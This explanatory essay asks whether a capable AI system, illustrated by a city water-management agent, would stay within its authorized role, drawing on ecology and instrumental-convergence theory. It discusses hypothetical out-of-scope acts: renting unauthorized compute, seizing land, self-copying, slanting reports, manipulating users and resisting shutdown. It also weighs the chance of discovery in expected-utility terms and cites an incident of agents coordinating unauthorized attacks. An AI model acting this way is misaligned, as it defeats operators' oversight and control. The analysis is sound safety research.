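# When a Capable AI System Would Stay Within a Limited Role

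## What it means for a capable AI system to stay in a niche

An AI system's niche is the limited set of tasks, resources and places in which it operates, such as checking card payments for fraud at one bank or assigning crews at one airline. Older systems stay in their niches because they can't do anything else. A chess program, for example, can only play chess. But many newer systems run on models that can also write software, read contracts and plan experiments. Such a system could take on more work, gather more computing power, or gain influence over matters its owners never meant it to handle. Its owners might also expand its role if that earned them more money.

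A capable AI system might stay in a limited role instead of expanding. Whether it could do so, and what would keep it there, depend on its goals, the downsides of growth, and what the people in charge of it want.

### A system that runs a city's water

An AI system that manages a mid-sized city's water network might read the pressure and flow sensors, set the pumps and valves, decide when to fill the reservoirs, and call out a repair crew when a leak seems likely. The water utility would give it access to those controls, a fixed allotment of computing power and an electricity budget. These authorizations make up the system's scope, meaning what the people in charge allow it to do and use. An out-of-scope action is anything beyond that, harmful or not. If the system logged into the city's traffic cameras to look for a burst main, it would be acting out of scope, even if it found one.

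The system is also an AI agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for a system that adaptively carries out complex tasks, uses tools and acts on its surroundings to pursue goals with little or no human oversight.

Now suppose the underlying software is a general model, one that handles many unrelated kinds of task. With other tools and instructions, it could trade electricity, audit the city's accounts or help design a drug. A specialist model, built or tuned for one kind of task, might run the pumps just as well but be useless for everything else. The specialist stays in its role because it can't do other work, so only the general model raises the question of why it stays. From here on, "capable" describes a system that could do useful work well outside its present job if it had the access. The definition mentions access because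 a model and the system built around it can have very different abilities. Mateusz points out in *Bounded AI might be viable* that wrapping a model in agent software can widen its abilities and that monitoring its reasoning can narrow them.

That essay also contains the idea closest to this one, a "Bounded AI" that has large effects, but only inside a chosen domain. The proposal achieves this mostly by limiting what the system can do. An AI lab assistant, for example, should understand chemistry and the research literature but should be bad at modelling human psychology and unable to copy itself to other machines. This is a sensible design goal, but it is a different problem, because the assistant stays in the lab largely because it would perform poorly elsewhere, while the water system would perform well in many settings.

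### What ecologists mean by a niche

The term "niche" comes from ecology. In *Concluding Remarks*, Hutchinson (1957) imagined a graph with an axis for every environmental condition that matters to a species, such as temperature, salinity and size of food. Each point on the graph is one possible state of the environment. Hutchinson called the region where the species could survive and reproduce indefinitely its fundamental niche. The realised niche is the part of that region that the species keeps when a competitor is present.

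Two small crustaceans show the difference between a fundamental and a realised niche. *Gammarus deubeni* can live in fresh water, as it does in Ireland and on most of the Scottish islands. In most of mainland Britain, though, *Gammarus pulex* occupies the fresh water, and it has two or three times the reproductive potential. *G. deubeni* tolerates salt better, so it has a refuge in brackish water. English streams are therefore part of its fundamental niche but not its realised niche.

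For the AI in the water system, the fundamental niche is everything it could do with suitable access, and the realised niche is the pumps and reservoirs. The question is why the realised niche should stay so much smaller. In the case of *G. deubeni*, the reason is a rival, but a rival does not always explain the gap, even in ecology. Hutchinson noted that *G. deubeni* is missing from some favourable, unoccupied spots on the Isle of Man, and that the biologist who had surveyed them could not say why. Ecologists have since widened the concept to cover such cases. Colwell and Rangel (2009) explain in *Hutchinson's duality* that the realised niche now also reflects places that a species has never managed to reach, and conditions that it could tolerate but that exist nowhere at present. An AI system with no network connection is in roughly the position of a species that cannot cross the sea.

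Colwell and Rangel note that Hutchinson's definition also makes a niche a property of the species. Earlier ecologists had treated it as a role in a particular environment, which one species or another might fill, or which might stand empty. Business talk about "finding a niche" follows the older usage, which can mislead here because the system has to stay limited, not just the role. The role of water manager would still exist if the system that filled it had also begun trading electricity.

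### Where the analogy fails

Unlike a crustacean's niche, an AI system's niche is partly set by policy, because people decide what the system may touch and can change that decision in an afternoon. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides the decision into three parts: the deployment context (the system's use and setting), its affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world), and its permissions (its authorizations to use them). The water system's link to the valves is an affordance, and the rule that it may open a valve without asking an engineer is a permission. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires, but they also expect economic and strategic pressure to lead people to widen all three.

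The fundamental niche of an AI system is unstable too. A vendor can replace the model inside the water system overnight, whereas a crustacean's tolerance for salt changes over many generations. Humans are a better comparison here than *Gammarus*. *Scaling the human niche (2025)* argues that the line between fundamental and realised niche blurs for humans, who have been enlarging both for hundreds of thousands of years. If the research station in Antarctica and the International Space Station count as human habitat, tools already let people live outside the range that their bodies tolerate, and AI systems use tools too.

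Another difference between organisms and AI systems, by contrast, makes staying in a niche look easier. Organisms reproduce, and natural selection favours the lineages that spread into room they can use. An AI system does not reproduce by default. If it spreads, there must be a particular cause, such as a goal that more resources would serve or a customer willing to pay for another copy. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that an AI system will fill the space available to it just because living things tend to.

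### Four directions of growth

Expansion means growth beyond the niche in the tasks a system does, the resources it uses, the number of copies running, or its influence over what people and institutions decide. A system can grow in one of these ways without growing in the others. For example, it might keep doing a single job while using a growing share of a city's electricity. Each kind of growth can begin with the system's own choices or with decisions by developers, operators and users.

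| Kind of expansion | Through the system's own choices | Through people's decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | It starts trading electricity to lower its pumping costs | The utility puts it in charge of the sewers |
| Resources | It rents outside computing power through the utility's account | The utility buys it a larger cluster |
| Copies | It starts a second instance of itself on an outside server | The vendor sells it to forty other cities |
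| Influence | It slants its reports so that the council funds the reservoir it favours | The council stops reviewing its plans and approves them by default |

Everything in the middle column is out of scope, while everything in the right-hand column is in scope because the people in charge have enlarged it. A perfectly obedient system can therefore expand enormously. A system can also act out of scope without expanding, for example if it once reads a file it wasn't authorized to read and nothing follows from the incident.

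In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) borrow a growth model from population ecology and count only active systems. Moving a system to another machine or restarting it doesn't add to the count, and a stored copy of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only once someone or something runs it. Agents also run out of computing budget, lose their access or get shut down, so a population grows only if new agents arrive faster than old ones disappear. The same accounting works for copies that people make, so a vendor that signs ten cities a year and loses ten is not expanding.

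It can be hard to tell which of the two columns a case belongs in. Stix and colleagues warn that a very advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it further access or permissions. The users would formally have made the decision, but a reasonable test is whether they would have agreed if they had had the same information as the system. If not, the growth belongs in the middle column.

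### Stable against what?

Ecologists have learned to distrust the word "stable". Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, collected 163 definitions of 70 different stability concepts and judged the general term "so ambiguous as to be useless". They recommend saying which property is meant, then specifying the variable under discussion, the baseline state, the disturbance, and the area and period covered.

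An AI system stays in a niche when the extent of its tasks, resources, copies and influence remains essentially unchanged from when it settled into the role. Grimm and Wissel call this constancy. Their term resilience, which means returning to a baseline after a temporary disturbance, fits less well because the disturbances that matter most here are usually permanent. For example, a system that has become more capable does not normally become less capable again the following year.

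The test consists of three disturbances. In one, the vendor installs a more capable model, which can do more with the same access and may find ways to get access that the old model missed. If the system then starts to spread, it had stayed in its niche at least partly because it lacked the ability to leave.

A fall in the price of outside resources can also weaken the reasons for staying in a niche. If computing power drops to a tenth of its price, or the city opens all its databases to any software that requests access, a system that stayed in its niche because growth was too expensive has less reason to stay. A utility that had refused to pay for more resources also has less reason to refuse.

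The remaining disturbance is the arrival of a rival, such as a product that runs water, power and traffic together. In ecology, the newcomer would probably shrink the incumbent's range, since two species limited by the same resource cannot normally share one uniform habitat. An AI product's range could either shrink or grow, because the utility might drop the old system, or the vendor might add power and traffic to keep the contract.

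A system is stable if it is still within its niche after such changes have had time to take effect, which for the water system probably means years and several model upgrades. Ten years with the same software, steady prices and no competitor would be very weak evidence of stability. Passing one test also doesn't count as passing another, and Grimm and Wissel warn against inferring the "stability" of a whole system from one stability property in one situation. The definition is neutral about whether growth is bad, so the niche still counts as unstable if the city hands over the sewers after a careful review and everything works well.

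### How an agent would compare staying with growing

Asking whether a system would choose to expand requires an account of choice, and the usual one is expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number representing how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the act. Under this account, the agent should choose the available act with the highest expected utility.

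The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the method with an umbrella and a 60 per cent chance of rain. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, which averages to 4, so the walker should take it. If the values are instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it, leaving it at home averages 4.4 and becomes the better choice. The outcomes are still ranked in the same order, but the choice changes because the gaps between their values have changed.

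A system that prefers more computing power to less may also not try to acquire more. Suppose the water system's utility is the percentage of hours in a year when every district has full pressure, and it reaches 99 within its scope. With outside computing power, rented without permission, it would reach 99.5. If the operators noticed, they would switch it off and return to a manual schedule that achieves 95. The expected utility of renting is 99.05 if the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, slightly better than staying within scope, but only 98.6 if the chance is 20 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that when growth offers only a small gain, the choice can depend on the risks.

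The half-point is the marginal return on the extra computing power, meaning the gain from adding one more unit to what the system already has. If the next unit would add only a tenth of a point, returns are diminishing. Bernoulli applied this idea to money in 1738, arguing that each further coin is worth less to someone who is already rich.

This is an idealization. According to the encyclopedia, expected utility theory often predicts human choices badly. A trained model may not have consistent preferences either. The calculation is still a good way to find out which facts an argument about expansion depends on.

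### Why the question bears on catastrophic risk

In many scenarios of AI catastrophe, the system expands. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines a version in which a goal-directed system acquires resources, protects itself and resists interference because doing so helps with almost any objective. Much of this scenario depends on that growth. An AI that runs a city's water system and never extends its control beyond the pumps could still do terrible harm to the city, and a failure there could cascade into hospitals and power stations, but the AI would have a much harder time escaping everyone's control.

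People can also expand a system's role. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* describes systems that actively undermine control measures, but also humans who passively cede control or deliberately release highly agentic systems. An argument that a system will stay in its niche therefore has to cover what people do as well as the system's own motives.

The evidence on those motives is thin and soon becomes outdated. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that an uncontrolled system would need, such as strategic deception and self-replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real deployments, and the two on self-replication conflicted. The studies tested no system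 newer than mid-2025. Crawley and Tanaka describe a later incident, outside any such test, in which agents at OpenAI set up a message board on the company's internal infrastructure and used it to coordinate unauthorized attacks on third-party systems.

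## Why resources outside the niche are useful for almost any goal

A capable AI system might leave its niche to get more energy, computing power, money or equipment, because most jobs, from running pumps to designing drugs, go better with more of them. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve a further goal, while a final goal is one it pursues for its own sake. The worry is that very different final goals could all lead to the same instrumental goal of getting more resources.

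Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of the argument in *The basic AI drives*. He described several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, including drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Designers can therefore prevent the behaviour, but choosing a harmless-sounding goal isn't enough.

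Bostrom (2012) generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so we can infer little about a system's aims from its intelligence. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that we can still predict some of its behaviour. Certain things, such as survival, better technology and more resources, would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file their tax returns without any urge to do so, because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

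Bostrom argues that a system with a purely local goal would still have a use for outside resources. An agent that values only what happens in one small region of space could use them to build computers that work out better ways to run the region, and defences to protect it. Likewise, the city water system from the previous section might have a goal that covers only the city's pipes, but outside computing power would improve its forecasts of demand and outside money would buy spare pumps.

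Bostrom's most dramatic cases involve an agent that has no serious rivals and can send self-copying probes into space, so each new resource takes very little effort to acquire. He accepts that agents without such technology may often find expansion not worth the effort, and that competition from similarly powerful agents can have the same effect. Those qualifications matter a lot for a water system, which has no probes and shares its surroundings with people who already own most of what it could use.

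### A model with regions and resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the argument into a mathematical model. They acknowledge that the theorems are easy to prove, but the model shows exactly which assumptions lead to expansion.

The model divides the universe into regions, each of which is in some state at each time step. The agent chooses an action for every region. That action and the region's current state determine its next state, so what happens in one region has no direct effect on another.

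The regions are linked only through the agent's resources, which can be energy, materials or a technology. At each step the agent divides some or all of its resources among the regions, and the actions it can take in a region depend on what it has allocated there. It starts the next step with whatever the regions return plus anything it held back.

The agent's utility is a sum over the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

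Here s₁ is the final state of region 1, and so on. The agent carries out a plan with the highest total among those its resources allow. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever state the region ends up in.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a single region in which every step gives back at least the resources it used, and at least one step gives back something extra. It may need resources to get started, but it doesn't permanently use up any. It is compatible with the agent's plans elsewhere if it borrows only resources that those plans don't need at the time.

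Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove as a lemma that if a workable plan gains the agent no resources from a region to which it is indifferent, adding a compatible cheap lunch there produces another workable plan with exactly the same utility. The other regions still get all the resources they would have had, and the region with the cheap lunch contributes the same utility as before. If the original plan was optimal, the new plan is too. This gives their first theorem, that whenever a compatible cheap lunch exists, at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region.

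A plan that leaves the region alone may still be just as good. But if the region's resources would let the agent get a better result elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. A version of the theorem also covers agents that care somewhat about the region. If the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most Δ, the conclusion still holds whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than Δ.

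The paper's example is a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with a separate weight for each region.

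Suppose one region has a weight of zero, and the other regions all have positive weights and start with at least m zeros between them. Every optimal plan then burns all or all but one of the bits in the zero-weight region. If two bits were left there and a 0 remained elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the two and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1.

Even if the region has a positive weight, the agent may change it. If two 0s remained there, the agent could burn one to turn the other into a 1, so an optimal plan leaves at most one 0. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask readers to imagine humans living in this region. An agent that cared about the region in its own way would rebuild it to suit its own preferences, which probably wouldn't match the residents'. The exception is a region that already has the form the agent likes best. If the region were all 1s and had the highest weight, any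 change would lower the total, so the agent would leave it alone.

### The water system and the meadow

Suppose the water system's world has two regions, the pipe network and a meadow beside the reservoir, and the system is indifferent to the meadow. The system has stored 100 units of energy for a coming drought, and 10 of them will sit idle until then. A solar plant on the meadow would take 10 units to build and would return 12 before the drought begins. Building the plant and getting the energy back have to count as one time step, because every step of a cheap lunch must return what it uses.

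With 100 units the system would keep every district at full pressure 99.0 per cent of the time, and with 102 units, 99.2 per cent. If that percentage is its utility, every optimal plan includes building the plant, although neither solar power nor land is part of the goal. The table shows how changes to the example affect this choice. All the figures are invented.

| Change to the example | Utility without the plant | Utility with the plant | Best choice |
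| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.0 | 99.2 | Build |
| Energy beyond 100 units doesn't improve the water supply | 99.0 | 99.0 | Either |
| The system gets 0.1 extra if the meadow stays as it is | 99.1 | 99.2 | Build |
| The system gets 0.5 extra if the meadow stays as it is | 99.5 | 99.2 | Don't build |
| The plant returns only 9 units | 99.0 | 98.9 | Don't build |
| A dispute with the landowner costs the system 0.3 | 99.0 | 98.9 | Don't build |

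The top row holds only if more energy improves the water supply, the system places no value on the meadow as it stands, the plant returns more than it uses, and building has no other drawbacks. The system must also be able to find and carry out the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no practical system can consider every possible plan, and that we can't use their model to predict when a more limited system would start to behave this way.

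When extra energy is useless, taking the meadow is no better than leaving it, so even a tiny drawback to taking it would be enough to save it. This happens with goals that are completely satisfied at some level. The landowner's dispute represents all the drawbacks that the simple accounting of resources leaves out. Another is the risk that the operators switch the system off, which outweighed a half-point gain in the previous section.

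Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that Earth's energy would still be worth something to a powerful AI, even though space has far more. They are replying to writers who have suggested that the larger supply in space would lead such an AI to leave people alone. An agent that has built a huge solar array in the asteroid belt can still gain from a small one in a meadow on Earth. It would ignore the meadow only if using it took more resources than it returned. They think that is unlikely for Earth as a whole, where a square metre of land receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day.

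The same reasoning applies to trade. The agent will buy electricity from its neighbours as long as buying gets it more than taking would. This is somewhat reassuring if the system is weaker than the people around it, since they can make taking less worthwhile, but much less so if nobody can stop the system.

### Results that hold for most goals

The solar plant example uses one particular utility function. *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) considers what would be best across many possible goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a simplified account of the theorems in that paper. In this account, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. The power of a state is roughly how well the agent could expect to do from there, averaged over all the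 reward functions it might have.

Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. They also prove that moving towards the larger set of options tends to be optimal in the same sense, provided the agent can't reach either set another way.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places to settle. It cares only about where it ends up, and the three possible endings are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the best ending is in the room. Shutting down is usually the wrong choice because it leaves the agent only one possible ending.

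These theorems don't require the agent to be indifferent to anything in particular, so they cover a much wider range of goals than the meadow example. However, they concern keeping options open, which an agent can sometimes do without growing. A water system that avoided shutdown but never acted on anything except its pumps would be consistent with the theorems. Turner and colleagues conjecture but don't prove that agents which care about the distant future will also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

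In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops the assumptions about regions and rewards. His agents face a series of choices and chance events that end in one of several outcomes. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. Each agent maximizes expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random. The distribution favours no outcome in advance, allows every pattern of preferences, and gives zero probability to the agent valuing all outcomes equally.

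Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose one of these random agents chooses between two options, one of which offers more power. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the option with more power as the other one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if it chooses it with probability 1.

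How widely useful power is depends on what "more power" means. Power is strictly convergent if the better position lets the agent do everything the other one does and more, and absolutely convergent if it widens the agent's possibilities in every direction. Tarsney suggests that energy, money and computing power come close to doing this, though he admits that it takes some idealization to say they help with every possible aim.

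He also compares positions that lead to different outcomes by asking whether one would contain the other if the outcomes were swapped. These comparisons give weaker results. Ordinary containment makes power only weakly convergent, and even widening in every direction makes it only strictly convergent.

In most real choices, neither position contains the other. If the water system builds on the meadow without permission, for example, it gains energy but may lose the trust that gives it access to the valves. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

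His proof uses two options that appeal to different kinds of agent. With four possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to one half, leaving one sixth for each of the others.

An agent that is easy to please has a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the other three. The first option lets it rule out the bad outcome and be sure of a good one, while the second gives it only a 5/6 chance of a good one. An agent that is hard to please has a utility of 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the rest, so its chance of a good outcome is 1/3 with the first option and 1/2 with the second. Which option more agents prefer depends on how many are of each kind, and we can't know that if we know nothing about their goals.

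The problem mostly disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better, whatever the agent's preferences over outcomes, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of AI systems that have a good chance of gaining such power, unless their prospects are already excellent or the downsides of trying are very large. It is much less useful for predicting what systems will do in a world like the present one, where many powerful parties limit each other. Other parties limit the water system today, but they might not be able to limit a far more capable successor, so the argument for expansion gets stronger as systems improve.

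### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few people try to become billionaires, because trying would take a lot of time and be likely to fail. Similarly, if an AI's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

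A common reply is that the downsides would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so we can't call the downsides small without assuming something about the agent's desires. The orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out such assumptions.

He then imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires. In a one-off decision, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. He does find some general tendencies to choose acts that leave less to chance, to preserve its current desires (at least in many simple cases) and to choose acts that allow more choices later. But he finds no general tendency to acquire resources.

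The result about one-off decisions is weaker evidence against expansion than it looks, because resources are useful mainly in later decisions. The tendency towards more choices is more relevant, and it partly supports Bostrom. But having more choices is not the same as having more resources, or even surviving. Gallow describes an agent that can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. The tendency towards more choices can lead it to play, because only playing can give it another choice.

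Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney treats an agent as caring only about the final outcome, so two routes to the same outcome are equally good. Gallow counts the agent's own choices as part of the outcome, so reaching full pressure with the utility's electricity differs from reaching it by using the meadow, and the system might strongly prefer the first. Gallow's approach seems more realistic, because developers can train systems on how they do a job as well as on whether it gets done.

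However, it doesn't follow that a system will stay in its niche. If we know nothing about a system's desires, it is as likely to enjoy taking land as to dislike it. Tarsney similarly argues that a built-in aversion to power would rule out absolute convergence, but that agents might still be more likely than not to choose power. A reliable dislike of expansion would need a source, most obviously training.

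### How much of the argument survives

Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. The third, and strongest, is that they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even fewer people would try to take over the world than would rob a bank.

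He argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't establish the strongest claim. In one objection, he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. Dreamland has more options than the world outside, so by the same theorems most reward functions favour entering it. If real agents would enter, we have an easy way to make them safe. If they would recognise that Dreamland is effectively shutdown, then we can't predict much about their behaviour by counting states.

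Thorstad also doubts that shuffling an agent's rewards tells us how the agent will behave. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of those acts would favour a crime, but that gives us no reason to expect one from a person with an ordinary upbringing. Developers likewise don't choose an AI system's goals at random.

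This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour by counting possible goals. It has less force against the meadow example, which depends on one specific goal that an engineer might plausibly choose. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, answers that designers could simply give the region where humans live a large weight. But the Bit Universe shows that a large weight can lead an agent to rebuild a region instead of leaving it alone. The designers would have to make the system value the right things about the region, which is harder than choosing a large weight.

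Thorstad is optimistic that AI systems can grasp what people value. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, and explained why that would be wrong. This suggests that a goal given in ordinary language needn't override everything else, but a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do with tools during a long task. The example is also easy, since almost anyone would recognize that giving everyone tumours is monstrous, while borrowing a neglected meadow might seem harmless.

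Thorstad's best arguments target the claim about catastrophe, but a system can leave its niche without causing one. If the water system builds its solar plant and then stops, humanity is in no danger, but the system is using land and equipment that nobody authorized it to use. A system expands in this sense if it pursues some extra resources. Thorstad does not dispute that people pursue resources in this modest way, working for wages without robbing banks.

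The general argument therefore holds in a limited form. A system with a narrow goal could still use outside resources to serve it, and not caring about the outside world wouldn't stop the system from taking them. But none of these results shows how much a real system would gain from outside resources or how much it would give up to get them. We need to know those amounts to predict that a particular system will expand. If we instead predict that it will stay, we need to know why staying is the better choice and whether that reason would still hold if circumstances changed.

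In the table, for example, the system doesn't build a plant that costs 10 units and returns 9. If solar panels fell to half the price, the plant would cost 5 units and the system would gain 4, worth about 0.4 points of utility. A system that had held back only because of the loss would now build the plant, but one that valued the untouched meadow at 0.5 points still wouldn't, because the meadow would be worth more to it than the gain.

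## Goals that can be fully satisfied

A goal is satiable if further resources add nothing once the agent has reached a certain level. In one version of the solar plant example, energy beyond 100 units did nothing for the water supply, so even a tiny drawback was enough to save the meadow.

Suppose the engineers ask the water system for full pressure 99 per cent of the time and don't care about anything beyond that. The system's utility is then min(p, 99), the smaller of 99 and the percentage p it achieves. If it can reach 99 within its scope, renting outside computing power to raise p to 99.5 adds nothing to its utility. Even a 1 per cent chance that the operators notice the rental and go back to their manual schedule, which achieves 95, makes renting the worse choice. Without the ceiling, the same system would rent the computing power even at a 10 per cent risk.

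A ceiling on the goal keeps the system within its niche only if the niche contains enough resources to reach that ceiling. If the engineers had set the ceiling at 99.5, the system would have had as much reason to rent outside computers as it had with no ceiling.

Many engineering goals set a target rather than an upper limit. Water pressure, for example, must be high enough to supply the taps but low enough not to burst the pipes. Biologists call keeping a quantity near its target homeostasis. But a target for the pressure doesn't limit the effort that goes into maintaining it. A system that has to hold the pressure at exactly 4 bar could always use another sensor or a larger backup pump, whereas one that has to keep it between 3.5 and 4.5 bar might already have all it needs.

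### Checking that the job is done

Bostrom considered an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there were really 32 and that they met the specifications. It could then keep acquiring resources to repeat the tests, since each one would make it a little more confident, though by less than the one before. Bostrom expected this behavior if it had no relevant downside, a condition that *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a forum post about the example, quotes in full.

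A small risk can keep a system within its role if it can almost fully achieve its goal there. Suppose the water system's goal is to get the city through a drought without cutting anyone off, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0. It would succeed with probability 0.99 within its scope and 0.999 with outside resources. Expanding would therefore gain it 0.009, and any larger expected loss would deter it. A 1 per cent chance that the operators would discover the expansion and shut the system down, ruining the drought plan, would be just enough to do so.

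If a system starts with a 0.01 chance of failure and each round of expansion cuts that chance to a tenth, the first round raises its chance of success by 0.009, the second by 0.0009 and the third by 0.00009. With a penalty of 0.001 per round, the system expands once and stops. With a penalty of 0.0001 it expands twice, and with no penalty it never stops. All the rounds together can't gain more than 0.01, so a one-time penalty larger than that for starting to expand would outweigh them all.

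The downsides of an action deter an agent only if they lower the agent's own utility. The paperclip agent's utility doesn't depend on the resources its tests consume, so the electricity they use won't deter it. The water system has more reason to hold back, because people can still interfere with its work during the drought. It has even more reason if its goal renews every year, because seizing equipment to double-check last year's deliveries would put next year's at risk.

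Designers might instead tell the agent to stop once it is 99 per cent sure of success. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* raises the worry that the agent could never be certain that it was 99 per cent sure, and so would keep checking its own confidence. The post's answer is that the agent can stop without knowing that it is 99 per cent sure, because the program halts when the estimate passes the threshold.

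Commenters on the post found a more serious problem. An agent that can rewrite its own code might delete the stopping rule if the rule isn't part of what it values. If the designers make the threshold part of what it values, the agent can benefit from a high estimate even if the estimate is wrong. Another commenter pointed out that after a few photographs of the paperclips, the main remaining doubt would be whether they were what the user meant. The agent could sensibly settle that by asking the user, which takes very few resources, but an agent that wanted maximum confidence would then carry on testing.

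### One goal without a ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that an AI could be satisfied enough to leave people alone. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they contrast a diver's desire for oxygen, which ends when the diver has enough, with the desire to make the world better, which may never end. A person with both desires is insatiable overall. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have many messy goals, and they argue that if even one can never be fully satisfied, the AI will want all the resources it can get.

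A participant in *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals*, a forum discussion from February 2026, gave a related reason. Exact indifference between two options is unusual, because something, however slight, nearly always favours one of them. It is even rarer for a mind to be unable to think of anything it would prefer to the way things are.

The sum of a satiable and an insatiable desire is indeed insatiable, but how far the agent expands depends on what the extra resources cost. Suppose an agent that holds x units of resources has the utility

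u(x) = min(x, 10)/10 + 0.001 ln(1 + x)

and pays a fixed amount of utility for each unit. The first term is satiable: it rises to 1 at ten units and then stays there. The second is a natural logarithm, which keeps growing forever, but more and more slowly. Beyond ten units, one more unit adds about 0.001/(1 + x), so the agent stops when that falls to the cost of a unit.

| Cost per unit | Where the agent stops | Net gain from going beyond 10 units |
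| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 10 | None |
| 0.00001 | 99 | 0.0013 |
| 0.000001 | 999 | 0.0035 |
| 0 | Never | No upper limit |

The agent stops acquiring resources at some point if they have any positive cost, but it acquires more before stopping as they get cheaper. In the lower rows, when the cost falls tenfold, the agent holds roughly ten times as much. So an agent that stays within ten units today may fail the test of cheaper resources even if its goals don't change.

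The gains are tiny, though. The agent already has a utility of about 1 at ten units, and going on to 999 would add only 0.0035, so a 1 per cent chance of losing everything would be enough to keep it at ten. Even if someone gave it a trillion times its present holdings, its utility would rise by only 0.028.

This reassurance depends on the second term being logarithmic. If it were 0.001x instead, the agent would stay at ten units as long as the disutility of getting another exceeded the 0.001 it would add. If the disutility were lower than that, the agent would take everything it could reach, because each unit would add as much as the last. Whether an insatiable goal is dangerous therefore depends on how quickly its returns diminish, as well as how much weight it has.

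Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with a superintelligence, which might lose almost nothing by expanding. They compare its effect on us with our effect on chimpanzees, which are endangered because people want land and wood, even though many people care about them. An AI with one weak insatiable goal might treat us similarly if none of its other goals gave it a reason not to. But a messy collection of goals could also include some that expansion would damage, and the argument from messiness gives no reason to expect only insatiable goals.

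### Defending what has been achieved

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a superintelligence that cares only about painting a particular car red. After painting it, the AI could use extra energy to make sure the car was red and build defences so that nobody ever painted it blue. If it wanted the car to stay red until the end of time, it might prepare for aliens who could arrive in millions of years.

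Checking can increase the agent's expected utility by at most the small chance that it has already failed. Defence can increase it much more, because over a long enough period almost anything will go wrong. Suppose the AI gets a utility of 1 if the car stays red for the whole period and 0 otherwise. The car has a 0.1 per cent chance of being repainted in any year, and a defence system would reduce that to 0.01 per cent.

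| Period | Chance of success without defences | Chance of success with defences | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| 10 years | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 100 years | 0.905 | 0.990 | 0.085 |
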